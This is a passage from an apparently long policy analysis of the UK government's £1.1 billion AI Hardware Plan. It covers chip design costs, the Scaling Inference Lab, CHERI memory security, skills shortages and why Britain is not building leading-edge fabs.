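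Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, and now attends Cabinet. His appointment probably did more to protect the plan than the division of responsibilities did, because he had already spent months answering for the policies behind it.

ARIA lost its chair during the same period. Matt Clifford, who had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, took a job at the AI company Anthropic. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called Clifford's intention to keep both roles "a clear conflict of interest". He resigned two days later, on 6 September, and agreed to stay until 6 November while DBIST looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic. The restriction was relevant to the plan because the Scaling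 Inference Lab is meant to show new chips to leading AI developers, and Anthropic is one of them.

### Whether the sums survived

The new government kept the plan, at least in public. Narayan promoted British AI chips in an interview with the Financial Times in July. The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026) still put the programme at £1.1 billion, but a newspaper repeating that figure is weak evidence that the budget is intact.

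The government's actions are better evidence. In August it announced a Sovereign AI Fund investment in a chip startup (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November the fund and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). These deals show that ministers were still willing to back chip companies, but the Sovereign AI Fund's share is outside the £1.1 billion, so it does not confirm any of the plan's five items.

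The first large confirmation came on 6 December, when the government announced AMC contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced them jointly with the Cabinet Office in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The contracts commit almost all of the AMC's £150 million and account for about 13% of the plan's £1.1 billion.

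They also suggest that the supercomputer is going ahead, since the chips are for the AIRR. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) gave the price of the AIRR as £750 million, but that figure is for the new supercomputer alone, and the AIRR as a whole has over £1 billion. Burnham's government does not appear to have published its own breakdown or said that it will cut any of the five items.

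## Money for chip design, research and training

Just under a fifth of the plan's £1.1 billion goes to hardware innovation (£120 million), skills (£80 million) and hardware security (£18 million). Most of it supports companies and people well before they have a chip to sell.

### The AI Hardware Innovation Programme

Public research funders pay for new ideas in university laboratories, and venture capitalists pay to expand companies whose chips work. Between those stages, a startup needs engineers, design software and prototypes but has no revenue. The UK government, like investors, calls this gap the "valley of death", and argues that it is especially wide in hardware because each round of trial and error takes longer and costs more.

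The government intends the AI Hardware Innovation Programme to take companies from a feasibility study to a working prototype. It will offer early-stage grants, help with prototypes, collaborative research and "mission-driven" programmes, though it did not name the missions in the plan. It is designing the programme with the research funder UKRI and the UK Semiconductor Centre. At most £100 million will be left after the Scaling Inference Lab's share, and the government has not said how it will split this between the four kinds of support.

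One funding call connected to the plan has already closed. According to the Innovation Funding Service's *Investor Partnerships* notice, small and medium-sized companies could apply between 1 September and 14 October 2026 for a share of up to £15 million. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, ran the call for semiconductors and advanced telecoms, with money from the business and culture departments. Officials wrote that the semiconductor part "contributes to" the AI Hardware Plan, but it is unclear whether the money comes out of the £120 million. No call in the programme's own name appears to have opened by early December.

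Applicants needed backing from an investor on Innovate UK's approved list before they could apply. Projects had to cost between £250,000 and £1 million for industrial research, or between £500,000 and £2 million for the later stage, experimental development. Innovate UK usually pays no more than 45% of a small company's costs at that later stage, so the largest project would receive about £900,000. The £15 million would cover around 16 grants of that size, and some of the grants will go to telecoms companies.

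Requiring a private investor gives taxpayers some protection, because someone else must also risk money on the company. But it excludes companies that cannot yet attract an investor, which are the ones with the largest funding gap. A grant to a company that already has an offer of investment may also pay for work that would have gone ahead anyway. The government could address this by dropping the requirement for the programme's early-stage grants, but it has not published the rules for them.

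### What an advanced chip costs

The most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs come from International Business Strategies, an American consultancy. In the late 2010s it put the cost of designing a chip at about $50 million for a 28-nanometre process, $300 million for 7 nanometres and $540 million for 5 nanometres. At the current exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, the 5-nanometre design would cost roughly £400 million, or four times what the innovation programme has left after paying for the Lab.

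These estimates are somewhat high for a startup because they cover large, complicated chips and the software to run them, which is one of the biggest costs. A small company can spend less by licensing more ready-made blocks, designing a simpler chip or choosing an older process. Recent funding rounds are a better guide to what young British companies need. Fractile, which designs inference chips, raised £165 million in May 2026. Salience Labs (2026), an Oxford company that makes optical switching chips for data centres, announced in October that it had raised $125 million, or about £94 million. The innovation programme could therefore pay for roughly one such round.

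Tape-out costs much less than design. The foundry must make a set of masks, the patterned plates used to project each layer of the circuit onto the wafer. A full set for one of the newest processes costs well over $10 million. A company that only wants to test its design can share a set with others on a multi-project wafer, which carries many designs. Each participant gets a small number of chips, and on older processes can pay as little as tens of thousands of pounds.

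£100 million would achieve the most if spent on shared runs like these. It could give 50 companies £2 million each for prototypes on shared wafers, but by International Business Strategies' figures it could not bring even one advanced accelerator to market. Companies whose prototypes succeed will have to raise the rest of the money elsewhere.

The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the prime minister, foresaw the problem of spreading money thinly. In its advice on a sovereign AI chip design industry, it recommends that the government coordinate investment from research to product, and accept that this means "deprioritising funding where there is less growth". Ministers adopted the recommendation to coordinate investment and built the plan around four stages, called develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale. They have said less about which funding to deprioritise, and they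 define AI hardware so broadly that sensors, power electronics and photonics can all compete for the same £100 million.

### Shared tools and the Semiconductor Catapult

CST also recommends giving small companies and academics affordable, timely access to the facilities they need. Several schemes already do some of this. The Chip Design Enablement Programme, the pilot that ministers promised in 2025, serves small companies. The System-on-Chip Design Accelerator gives researchers Arm's design blocks and a ready-made platform to put them on.

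A platform saves researchers a lot of work. A new circuit for multiplying matrices faster cannot be tested in silicon on its own. It also needs a processor to control it, memory and connections to the outside world, which together with the circuit make a system-on-chip. If the platform supplies the other parts, a small university team can concentrate on the circuit it invented and still produce a design that a foundry can make.

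In 2025 ministers promised two research centres, Neuroware at UCL and CHIMES at Sheffield. They belong to a group of four called Innovation and Knowledge Centres. The other two are Cornerstone at Southampton, which works on silicon photonics, and REWIRE at Bristol, which works on materials for power electronics.

In October the government added a UK Advanced Chip Design Academy. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy* reports that researchers from across the country will be able to use commercial design tools there and have their designs made and tested. The academy's £18 million came from the Autumn Budget, more than four months after the plan, so it is not part of the £1.1 billion. It is also separate from the £18 million in the plan for hardware security. The academy's work overlaps with that of the System-on-Chip Design Accelerator, so researchers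 may be unsure which to approach.

A company that has a chip must still package it, connect it to other components, cool it and show that the assembly works. The government has given this job to the Semiconductor Catapult, called the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult until this summer. Companies can hire its engineers and equipment at laboratories in Newport, Bristol and Glasgow. Semiconductor Today's *UK launches Semiconductor Catapult to strengthen sovereign capabilities in AI hardware* lists four specialities: advanced packaging, power electronics and cooling, photonics, and radio-frequency and mixed-signal circuits.

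The old Catapult worked on compound semiconductors, which are good for handling light, radio signals and high voltages, but AI processors are almost always made of silicon. In its first phase, the new Catapult will therefore build core silicon skills while helping customers check their designs. In the second, it will demonstrate complete systems and offer routes to small-volume production. Its chief executive, Caroline O'Brien, describes its markets as AI hardware and defence, so AI companies will share its engineers with defence customers.

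The Catapult should be most useful to companies whose products combine silicon with photonics or power electronics, since it already has expertise in those two fields. It currently has less to offer a company like Fractile, whose main difficulty is designing a fast digital chip. The new role came with no stated budget, so it is hard to judge how quickly the Catapult can acquire the skills it lacks.

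### The Scaling Inference Lab

A chip that works perfectly in the laboratory can still speed up a data centre less than expected. Suppose a system answers a request by spending half its time on arithmetic and half on moving data. A chip that does the arithmetic ten times faster shortens the job by only 45%, making the system less than twice as fast. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), an article published in September, gives such shortfalls as the reason for testing new components in whole racks, the cabinets of servers that fill a data centre. A modest-looking component can also prove valuable because it removes the bottleneck.

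Large technology companies can run such tests themselves, but startups rarely can, because a rack of AI servers costs millions of pounds and the leading suppliers sell closed systems in which an outsider cannot easily swap one part. ARIA set up the Scaling Inference Lab to provide an open alternative. CommonAI (2026), the non-profit company that runs the Lab, announced in February that it would receive an initial £16 million of ARIA's £50 million. The plan adds £20 million, which brings the Lab's budget to £70 million.

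ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, the agency's page on the wider research programme, describes the method. Each rack combines one unproven technology, such as an accelerator, a type of memory or a network, with components that already work. Real users then run AI models on it, and engineers compare the whole system's performance with that of commercial products. Because only one part is new, they can tell whether it caused any difference. ARIA plans a new rack every six months.

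Participating companies must bring their technology and match ARIA's support with money, technical work or both. ARIA pays to integrate and test the rack, and CommonAI chooses the participants. This is a fairly good bargain for a startup, because it can contribute its engineers' time when cash is short. But a company needs a nearly finished product and spare engineers before the Lab can help it.

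The Lab has announced four groups of machines, which it calls clusters:

| Cluster | Partner | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | Quettaflop AI | whether older and cheaper GPUs can run models usefully if each handles a different stage |
| Heterogeneous orchestration | Callosum | whether software can divide work well among different kinds of accelerator |
| Optical circuit switching | Oriole Networks | whether a network that uses only light removes delays between chips |
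| Optical computing | Lumai | whether a processor that calculates with light can serve AI models |

Only Lumai's cluster tests a new kind of processor. The others aim to get more out of existing chips, so they are less risky in that respect. If Quettaflop's experiment shows that old GPUs are good enough, it could reduce demand for new accelerators, including British ones.

### What the Lab measures

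A fair comparison is difficult because speed can be measured in several ways. InferenceMAX, an open benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports how many tokens a system produces, its performance per dollar and its tokens per megawatt of power. A system can do well on all three by batching many users together and still be slow for each of them. The Lab would need to publish speed per user alongside cost and energy for buyers to understand its results.

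Gavin Ferris, CommonAI's chief executive, promised "open benchmarks, and measurable progress" in comments to IT Brief UK. ARIA has also brought in Sequrity.AI to optimise the software on the first clusters and help ensure they are benchmarked against the best commercial systems. But a company that has spent months tuning the experimental machine has little reason to tune a commercial one as carefully, and a badly tuned Nvidia server is easy to beat. Publishing the software and settings for both machines would let outsiders check whether the comparison was fair.

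The commercial systems also keep improving. ARIA launched its Scaling Compute programme in 2024 to make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run, and funded 12 research projects. By early 2025 it was describing its goals as "moving targets" and had begun continuously comparing new technologies with those on the market. If a rack's technology reaches customers two GPU generations from now, beating today's best GPUs will show little about whether it can compete.

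The Lab's strongest selling point is that a good result could help a startup win customers. Lumai won one of December's AMC contracts, and the government will install the company's Iris servers in the AIRR. The other winners, Fractile and OLIX, are not among the Lab's announced technology partners, so companies did not need a place in the Lab to get a contract. ARIA does not appear to have published measurements from any of the four clusters, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lumai's test influenced the government's choice.

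The Lab's long-term governance and funding are also unsettled. In September ARIA was looking for a director whose job would include working them out. A test facility that customers trust has to keep buying new commercial hardware for comparison, and £70 million will not last indefinitely at current prices.

### Oriole's optical network

Ministers cited Oriole Networks in June as evidence that the Lab was already producing results. Oriole, which University College London researchers founded in 2023, had announced the same day that it would build a network for AI chips that carries data entirely as light. SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker AMD is supplying the GPUs, CPUs and technical help, while Oriole provides its networking system, PRISM.

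Most data centres already use optical fibre, but each switch converts the light into an electrical signal to route the data, then turns it back into light for the next stretch of fibre. Each conversion takes time and power. PRISM avoids these conversions with optical circuit switching, which sets up a continuous path of light between the sender and the receiver.

Google and several other companies already use or sell optical switches, as Fierce Network's *Oriole Networks pushes pure photonic networking for AI data centers* explains. Many of these steer light with tiny moving mirrors, which typically take milliseconds to change position. That is fast enough for connections that last minutes, but far too slow for chips that exchange small pieces of data with a different chip every few microseconds. Oriole says PRISM changes paths within nanoseconds. A receiver normally also has to resynchronise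 with each new sender, which can take longer than the switching itself. According to Gazettabyte, a trade publication, Oriole claims to have avoided that delay but has not disclosed how.

Oriole's chief executive, James Regan, told Fierce Network that PRISM would have a delay of 10 nanoseconds, compared with 250 for one of the best electrical switches. The company also claims it can cut power use in the core of the network by 81% and reduce GPU idle time from about 60% to less than 1%. If the idle-time figure held in general, the same GPUs would do about two and a half times as much work.

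The shorter switching delay cannot explain such a large gain by itself, at least in a small system. Llama 3 70B needs 14 milliseconds per token on one Blackwell GPU, so eight GPUs sharing its weights could read them in 1.75 milliseconds. The model has 80 layers, and with the usual way of dividing it the GPUs exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Saving 240 nanoseconds on each exchange saves about 0.04 milliseconds per token, or around 2%. Systems with thousands of GPUs would gain more, because their data passes through several switches and is delayed by congestion. But a faster network would not reduce the time the chips spend waiting for their own memory.

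The 81% figure for power savings covers only the core of the network, and GPUs use most of the electricity in an AI data centre. The total electricity bill would therefore fall by far less than 81%, though the saving could still be worth having, especially for a data centre that cannot get a bigger grid connection.

These doubts are a good reason for the trial. AMD and Oriole can measure how much the network matters by running the same models on the same GPUs with and without PRISM. Sameh Boujelbene, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network that Oriole had a substantial opportunity if its technology proved viable at scale. Boujelbene put the whole market for networks that connect AI chips at close to $200 billion by 2030.

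Both companies presented the project as Oriole's first commercial deployment, which is generous because it is part of a publicly funded test in which participants match ARIA's contribution. An order from a cloud company spending its own money would be much stronger evidence of commercial demand. Oriole says it has settled its designs for a wider rollout in 2027, and Regan said in June that it was raising money and in talks with possible customers. By then it had raised about $35 million in total, little more than a quarter of what Salience Labs raised in October for its own optical switches. AMD's venture arm was among Salience's investors, so AMD is backing more than one approach.

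### CHERI and hardware security

The plan's £18 million for hardware security will support joint work between government, industry and universities, including on memory security. The government specifically mentions CHERI, a British memory-protection technology for which it set aside £24 million in 2025, but has not said that CHERI will get all of the new money.

Most operating systems are written in C or C++. Programs in these languages find data using pointers, and an ordinary pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. The processor has no record of where the data at that location ends, so a faulty program can read or write past it. The Heartbleed bug, made public in 2014, was an error of this kind. An attacker sent a web server a short message, claimed it was up to 64 kilobytes long and asked for it back. The server returned the message and whatever followed it in memory, which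 could include passwords and encryption keys.

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International have been developing since 2010, replaces pointers with capabilities. On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits. Half of them hold the address, and the other half record the limits of the memory the program may reach through the capability and what it may do there, such as read but not write. A separate bit, called the tag, shows that the capability is genuine.

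When a program asks for 20 bytes of memory, it receives a capability that covers exactly those 20 bytes. Each time the program uses the capability, the processor checks its tag, limits and permissions before accessing the memory. If the program tries to read the 21st byte, the processor blocks the read and interrupts the program. A program can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them. If an attacker overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, so the forged pointer can't be used. If limits had been set around the incoming message, a server attacked through Heartbleed would have stopped with an error instead of leaking private data.

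Limits alone do not stop a program from freeing a piece of memory and later using an old pointer to it, after the system has given the same space to something else. The old capability still has a valid tag and the right limits. To prevent this, the system has to find and cancel old capabilities before it reuses the space, which takes extra time.

CHERI's potential benefit is still large. Microsoft has said that around 70% of the security flaws it fixes each year are memory errors, and its researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI could have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory errors reported in 2019. CHERI does not protect against a stolen password or a program that correctly carries out a bad instruction.

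The main obstacle to wider use is that CHERI requires new processors. Few people own these chips, so software makers have little reason to prepare for them, and because hardly any software uses CHERI, chipmakers have little reason to add it. Software also has to be adapted, but when Cambridge researchers adapted about six million lines of desktop software, they changed only about 1,600 of them (0.026%). CHERI's larger pointers also take up more memory and can slow programs down.

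Chipmakers also have a cheaper alternative in memory tagging, which Arm already offers and recent phones use. It gives each small block of memory one of 16 labels and checks that any pointer used to access the block has the same label. A wrong pointer has about a one in 16 chance of matching by chance, so the protection is weaker than CHERI's, but existing programs need few changes. Developers can avoid most memory errors in new software by writing it in a safer language such as Rust. CHERI is most attractive for the large amount of old C and C++ code that nobody will pay to rewrite.

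The government has already spent £70 million trying to break the deadlock through an earlier programme, Digital Security by Design. As part of it, Arm built Morello, a prototype processor with CHERI that researchers and companies began testing in 2022. Morello showed that the idea worked on a fast modern processor, but it was never meant to be a product. Another £18 million of research can improve the software and help smaller chipmakers, but it does little about the shortage of customers. Ministers said in the plan that public buyers could set expectations for security. They did not commit to requiring CHERI in any government systems, though this would probably do more for its adoption than the research programme.

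CHERI is indirectly relevant to AI. It protects processors that run ordinary software, such as the CPUs that control an AI server and the small controllers that manage its power and network. It does much less for an accelerator's arithmetic units, which mostly carry out long sequences of multiplications. But an attacker who wants to steal a model's weights would probably go through the ordinary software around the accelerator, where memory errors are common.

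### Training chip engineers

The government estimates that the British semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. It blames an ageing workforce, too few students on the relevant degree courses and a low proportion of graduates who join the industry. The shortage is worst in chip design.

An estimate like this adds the jobs that growth will create to the number of people who will leave, then subtracts those expected to join. The plan gives only one of the assumptions, that the sector will grow by 7% a year. A Perspective Economics study, which the UK government published on the same day, found that the sector employed 16,350 people in 2024/25. If employment grew by 7% a year, it would reach about 22,900 after five years, an increase of 6,600. The other 3,800 missing workers would then be people who leave and are not replaced, or about 760 a year. This rough calculation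 assumes that the shortfall estimate starts from the same workforce, which it may not.

The growth rate looks optimistic. Employment rose by 7% between the study and its predecessor, apparently over two years, or about 3.5% a year. The study projects that revenue will rise from £10.6 billion to about £14 billion in 2030 on current trends, or between 5% and 6% a year, and companies can usually increase revenue without hiring at the same rate. If employment grew by 3.5% a year, it would add about 3,100 jobs in five years, and the shortfall would shrink to roughly 6,900. If the plan succeeds, however, new chip companies will need more designers, and the government says demand could therefore exceed current projections.

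To reduce this shortfall, the government is offering undergraduate bursaries in subjects such as electrical engineering and materials science. It funded 300 in the academic year 2025–26 and plans 400 in 2026–27 and 500 in 2027–28. Even if every bursary went to a different student and all of them took jobs in the industry, they would fill 1,200 vacancies, or 12% of the estimated shortfall. Many will not graduate in time, because a student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2027 will finish in the summer of 2030, and one on a four-year course will finish a year later.

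The £48 million semiconductor skills programme pays for bursaries, outreach in schools and fellowships for teaching chip design. A bursary can persuade a teenager to study electronics, but it has little effect on the salary a chip company offers three or four years later. Some bursary holders would have chosen the same degree anyway, and others will take their skills to banks or software companies. Outreach could eventually reach many more people than the bursaries, although a 14-year-old who hears about chip design today will not work as a chip designer until well into the 2030s.

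The government is spending £32 million of the £45 million in new skills money on doctoral training. Of that £32 million, £20 million will support 500 more British PhD students through TechFirst, a national programme for technology skills. This is £40,000 per student, or £10,000 a year over four years if all of it reached the students. The standard stipend for a British PhD student is about £21,000, so a top-up of that size could make a difference to a young engineer choosing between a doctorate and a job. Not all 500 will work on chips, because the money is for several "strategically critical fields".

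The remaining £12 million will pay for a Centre for Doctoral Training in Chip Design, where students will train as a group. A four-year doctorate costs at least £100,000 in stipend and fees, so this money alone could fund a little over 100 students. Companies often contribute to such centres, which would raise the number.

On the most favourable assumptions, these students and the bursary holders total about 1,800 people, or 17% of the estimated shortfall. Doctorates could make hiring harder in the short term, because a graduate who starts a PhD in 2026 will not be available to employers until about 2030. They make more sense for training the specialists who will lead design teams in the next decade.

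Arm will provide expertise for the training through a partnership with TechFirst, and will advise on how to match courses to the way engineers design chips. Neither side has said how many students or how much money the partnership will involve. Richard Grisenthwaite, Arm's chief architect, said the company wanted a strong supply of semiconductor engineers. Arm is one of the country's largest employers of chip designers, so it would benefit directly. Startups will be competing with Arm to hire these engineers, but they might benefit too, since people who train on Arm's technology can use it elsewhere.

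Companies that need staff before 2030 will have to look beyond new graduates. The government is reviewing which apprenticeships and short courses employers can pay for through the Growth and Skills Levy, to train more people in chip design and verification (finding faults in a design before tape-out). The three AMC winners will also offer graduate schemes, apprenticeships and T-level placements, which give technical students aged 16 to 19 work experience.

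Experienced engineers from abroad could start soonest. The government offers help with relocation, faster visas and repayment of visa fees, but only for "world-class" talent. A startup might recruit its chief architect this way but would still have to pay the ordinary visa costs for most of the project's verification engineers.

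## What the plan does for chip manufacturing

Under the AI Hardware Plan, the UK government offers British companies help in using existing chip factories, mostly abroad, and better access to prototyping at home in fields where Britain is already strong. The plan does not fund any new chip factories. Ministers wrote in it that they would "not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains".

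### From prototype to production

According to the government, Britain has excellent research facilities and can make prototypes in small numbers, but it has too little pilot-scale capacity. A university cleanroom can prove an idea by making one good laser, but a customer wants to know how many of the next thousand will fail. A pilot line shows this by repeating the same process over many wafers.

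The lack of pilot lines mainly hurts companies that make photonic or power chips, because their manufacturing method is often part of the invention. A pilot line for such chips would do little for Fractile and other designers of digital processors, who need access to leading-edge fabs abroad and struggle to get it.

DSIT had already commissioned a study of the problem. The Institute for Manufacturing's *UK Semiconductor Infrastructure Initiative* (2023) examined five possible investments: a silicon line for prototypes, advanced packaging, a compound semiconductor foundry open to any company, shared design tools and a coordinating body. The government has since set up the coordinating body, now the UK Semiconductor Centre, put modest sums into design tools and assigned packaging to the Semiconductor Catapult. It does not appear to have paid for the silicon line or the open foundry, which would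 be among the most expensive items.

The Welsh universities of Cardiff and Swansea are looking at part of this gap themselves. In November, according to Semiconductor Today's *Cardiff and Swansea universities sign MoU*, they agreed to explore a shared pilot foundry for compound semiconductors, but a working line is still a long way off.

### The foundry network

The government promises that the UK Semiconductor Centre will build a "trusted network of manufacturing and foundry partners". The plan does not name any partners or give the network a budget. The Centre received up to £19 million in 2025, roughly the price of one or two full mask sets for a leading-edge chip. It can introduce companies to foundries, but it has too little money to buy much capacity for them.

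An introduction to a foundry is still useful. Before engineers can lay out a chip, they need the foundry's process design kit, a confidential set of files that describes its transistors and the rules a layout must follow. The company then has to book a manufacturing run and, for most AI accelerators, a place on a packaging line. Foundries give priority to customers like Nvidia and Apple, which order large numbers of wafers. An intermediary can vouch for small companies and pool their orders. Europractice, a European service whose partners include a British government laboratory, has done this for universities for decades, so the idea is sound, at least for prototypes.

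The Centre's first agreement after the plan's launch came within about a week. It was with Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan. Verdict reports that the deal came amid wider technology talks between the UK and Japan, whose prime ministers met on 14 June. In a press release carried by TMCnet (2026), the Centre's chief executive, Andy McLean, called the agreement an important step towards the manufacturing partnerships in the plan.

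The UK Semiconductor Centre's agreement with Rapidus is a memorandum of understanding. *UK Semiconductor Centre and Rapidus partner to expand access* (Tyler, 2026) describes the Centre as a facilitator for eligible British organisations. Rapidus will begin by sharing information and holding discussions, according to GoPhotonics' *Rapidus and UK Semiconductor Centre Signs MoU for Future Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Nobody has announced any reserved wafers or a price.

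Rapidus needs customers and has designed its fab for small batches, so a British startup might get more attention there than at TSMC. But Rapidus is still in pilot production and aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. A startup that chose it for a first product would be taking a risk on an untested factory as well as an untested chip. Taiwan therefore remains the more obvious choice. *UK's AI sovereignty pitch* (Yu, 2026) summarises the British approach as doing research at home and scaling up with Taiwan.

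### What British fabs make

Britain has chip factories, and several are expanding. Most make components, other than processors, that AI data centres or electric cars need.

| Company | Site | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Vishay | Newport | power chips |
| Nexperia | Greater Manchester | power transistors |
| Seagate | Derry | recording heads for hard drives |
| Pragmatic | Durham | flexible chips for uses such as smart labels |
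| Octric | County Durham | compound semiconductors for defence |

The UK government's *UK Semiconductor Sectoral Analysis* (2026), the Perspective Economics study published alongside the plan, reports that Nexperia expanded its 200-millimetre wafer production line by about 7% by the end of 2025. Pragmatic has opened another cleanroom and expects to create 500 jobs by 2030. Octric is rebuilding its ability to make gallium nitride chips, partly with public money.

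None of these fabs could make a leading AI processor. The Council for Science and Technology's *Building a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry in the UK* (2025) points out one reason, which is that British fabs are strong in compound semiconductors, while CPUs and GPUs use pure silicon. Nexperia's Manchester fab does use silicon, but it makes power transistors and is no closer to making a GPU. A power transistor has to withstand high voltages and carry large currents, so its designers have little use for the smallest possible features, whereas a processor needs billions of tiny switches packed together.

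Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors. Intel's Pentium III of 1999 had about 28 million on 106 square millimetres, using 180-nanometre technology of a kind still common on 200-millimetre production lines. At that density, Blackwell's transistors would cover about 25 200-millimetre wafers.

To print the smallest chip features, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. They cost around $220 million each, so the plan's entire £1.1 billion would buy six. A leading-edge fab needs more than that, along with hundreds of other machines and engineers who can run them.

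### The price of a leading fab

TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. At $1.33 to the pound, the budget for one fab is about 15 times that of the entire AI Hardware Plan. Foreign subsidies are also much larger than the plan. Quinn, in the technology news site DIGIT, compares public support for chips in several countries, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* breaks down the American CHIPS Act of 2022.

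| Item | Amount | Multiple of the £1.1bn plan |
|---|---|---|
| French support for chips | $3.1bn | 2 |
| German support for chips | $21.5bn | 15 |
| One TSMC fab in Arizona, full cost | about $22bn | 15 |
| CHIPS Act grants for manufacturing | $39bn | 27 |
| All American support for chips | over $114bn | 78 |

The CHIPS Act also provided $13 billion for research and training and a 25% tax credit for manufacturing investment, which Congress has since raised to 35%. The tax credit probably explains much of the difference between the Act's $52 billion in direct funding and Quinn's total.

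A government need only pay part of the cost of a fab. TSMC's grant for Arizona was $6.6 billion, about 10% of the $65 billion. If Britain matched that share and the original 25% tax credit, it would pay up to 35% of the cost of a $22 billion fab, or about £5.8 billion. Older technology is cheaper but still beyond the plan's budget. Germany is contributing €5 billion to a fab that TSMC is building in Dresden with three European partners, where the most advanced chips will be 12-nanometre.

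A subsidy can also fail to produce a fab. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion to build two in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in 2025. American policy no longer focuses on subsidising foundries alone. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes the new aim as supporting a broad range of AI computing technology. That makes American policy look a little more like the British plan, although the United States already has fabs under construction.

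A British fab would also be expensive to run. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts British industrial electricity at three times American prices. A fab drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost £175 million at 20p per kilowatt-hour and £58 million at a third of that price. The difference each year would equal about a tenth of the plan's £1.1 billion, before any discounts for heavy users.

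The fab would then need customers. A fab that processed 20,000 wafers a month, with about 60 large processors on each, could make more than 14 million processors a year before subtracting defective ones. British startups will not need anywhere near that many soon, so the owner would have to win orders from the American companies that TSMC already supplies.

### Whether Britain should make its own

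Ministers of both parties have rejected competing with East Asia. In 2023 Paul Scully, then the Conservative technology minister, said that "we are not going to recreate Taiwan in south Wales", according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets as *UK chip sector cannot ‘recreate Taiwan in south Wales’, says tech minister*. Policy Exchange's *Semiconductors* reaches a similar conclusion because Britain has no large manufacturer like Germany's Infineon on which to build a bigger industry. The think tank blames this partly on inconsistent policy between the 1970s and the 1990s. The state founded a chipmaker, Inmos, in 1978, helped it open a factory in Newport and sold it in 1984.

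James Wise, the venture capitalist who chairs the government's Sovereign AI unit, argues that Britain can be secure without making its own chips. He told the podcast Anglofuturism that resilience means nobody can switch off a country's chips overnight, and that this requires three or four suppliers.

That standard is hard to meet for leading-edge processors. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only companies outside China that offer to make them for others, and Rapidus hopes to become the fourth. TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Designers cannot switch foundries quickly because each foundry has its own process. Moving a finished chip means redoing much of the layout, licensing new versions of some design blocks and paying for new masks, which can easily take a year. A British startup with one product and one foundry would have no second supplier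 in a crisis.

The foundry network therefore leaves Britain's main dependence in place. The United States could also still block foundries that use American equipment from making chips for Britain. In 2020 it barred such foundries from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Britain is an ally and unlikely to receive the same treatment.

A fab in Britain would reduce the danger from a war over Taiwan but do less about the American veto, because the fab would need American machines and spare parts. Some chips also cross international borders 70 times during production, according to Policy@Manchester (2025), the University of Manchester's policy unit.

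For example, Nexperia's European fabs did not protect its European customers from a chip shortage in 2025. The company is based in the Netherlands and owned by a Chinese group. It makes most of its wafers in Europe, including in Manchester, but packages most of its chips in China. When the Dutch government took control of key decisions at the company that year, China blocked exports of the finished chips, and carmakers around the world ran short.

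*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where chip companies have their headquarters and countries where production takes place, and finds that neither connection alone establishes government control. Location does give a government some power. In 2022 UK ministers ordered Nexperia to sell its Newport fab on national security grounds, which they could not have done if the fab had been in Taiwan. Vishay bought the fab in 2024.

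In 2024 the British government paid £20 million for a County Durham factory, now called Octric, because the factory made gallium arsenide chips for military equipment and had lost its main customer. John Healey, now Chancellor, was Defence Secretary at the time. The government could afford the purchase because the technology was specialised and the volumes were small.

Policy@Manchester (2026) agrees that spending tens of billions on leading-edge silicon fabs was never realistic, but still wants domestic fabrication to be a priority. These positions are compatible if domestic fabrication means pilot lines, specialist fabs or the older silicon technology that Goodacre recommends. The government is right to leave leading-edge manufacturing to allies, but it has less reason not to fund these cheaper options.

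The plan could also have paid for reserved capacity abroad. Press reports have put the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at around $20,000, so 1,000 wafers would cost about £15 million, enough for some 60,000 large processors before accounting for defects. Memory and packaging would cost extra, and the reservation would not hold in a war. But it would give small companies more secure access to production than a memorandum does.

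### Narayan's promise to build chips in Britain

The new government initially sounded more ambitious. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported that Burnham promised to reindustrialise Britain and use public procurement to support its industry. Days later, Narayan told the Financial Times that this effort centred on building AI chips in Britain, according to The News International. UnHerd (2026) quotes him as "focused on AI chips being built here", because he saw most of the economic value, leverage and supply constraints in hardware.

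"Built" could mean designed, manufactured or both. TechNews' *英國 AI 副大臣：晶片製造和硬體建設是再工業化重點* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the interview, took it to include manufacturing, and Gavin Haynes of UnHerd says Narayan also discussed the need for chip factories. Haynes accuses him of blurring the difference between designing chips and making them, and argues that a supply chain already established in East Asia will not move to Britain. Narayan did acknowledge that Britain's manufacturing base was limited, and presented the country's strength in design as the starting point. He asked for easier visas, faster planning decisions and continued state investment, which would help a design company as much as a factory.

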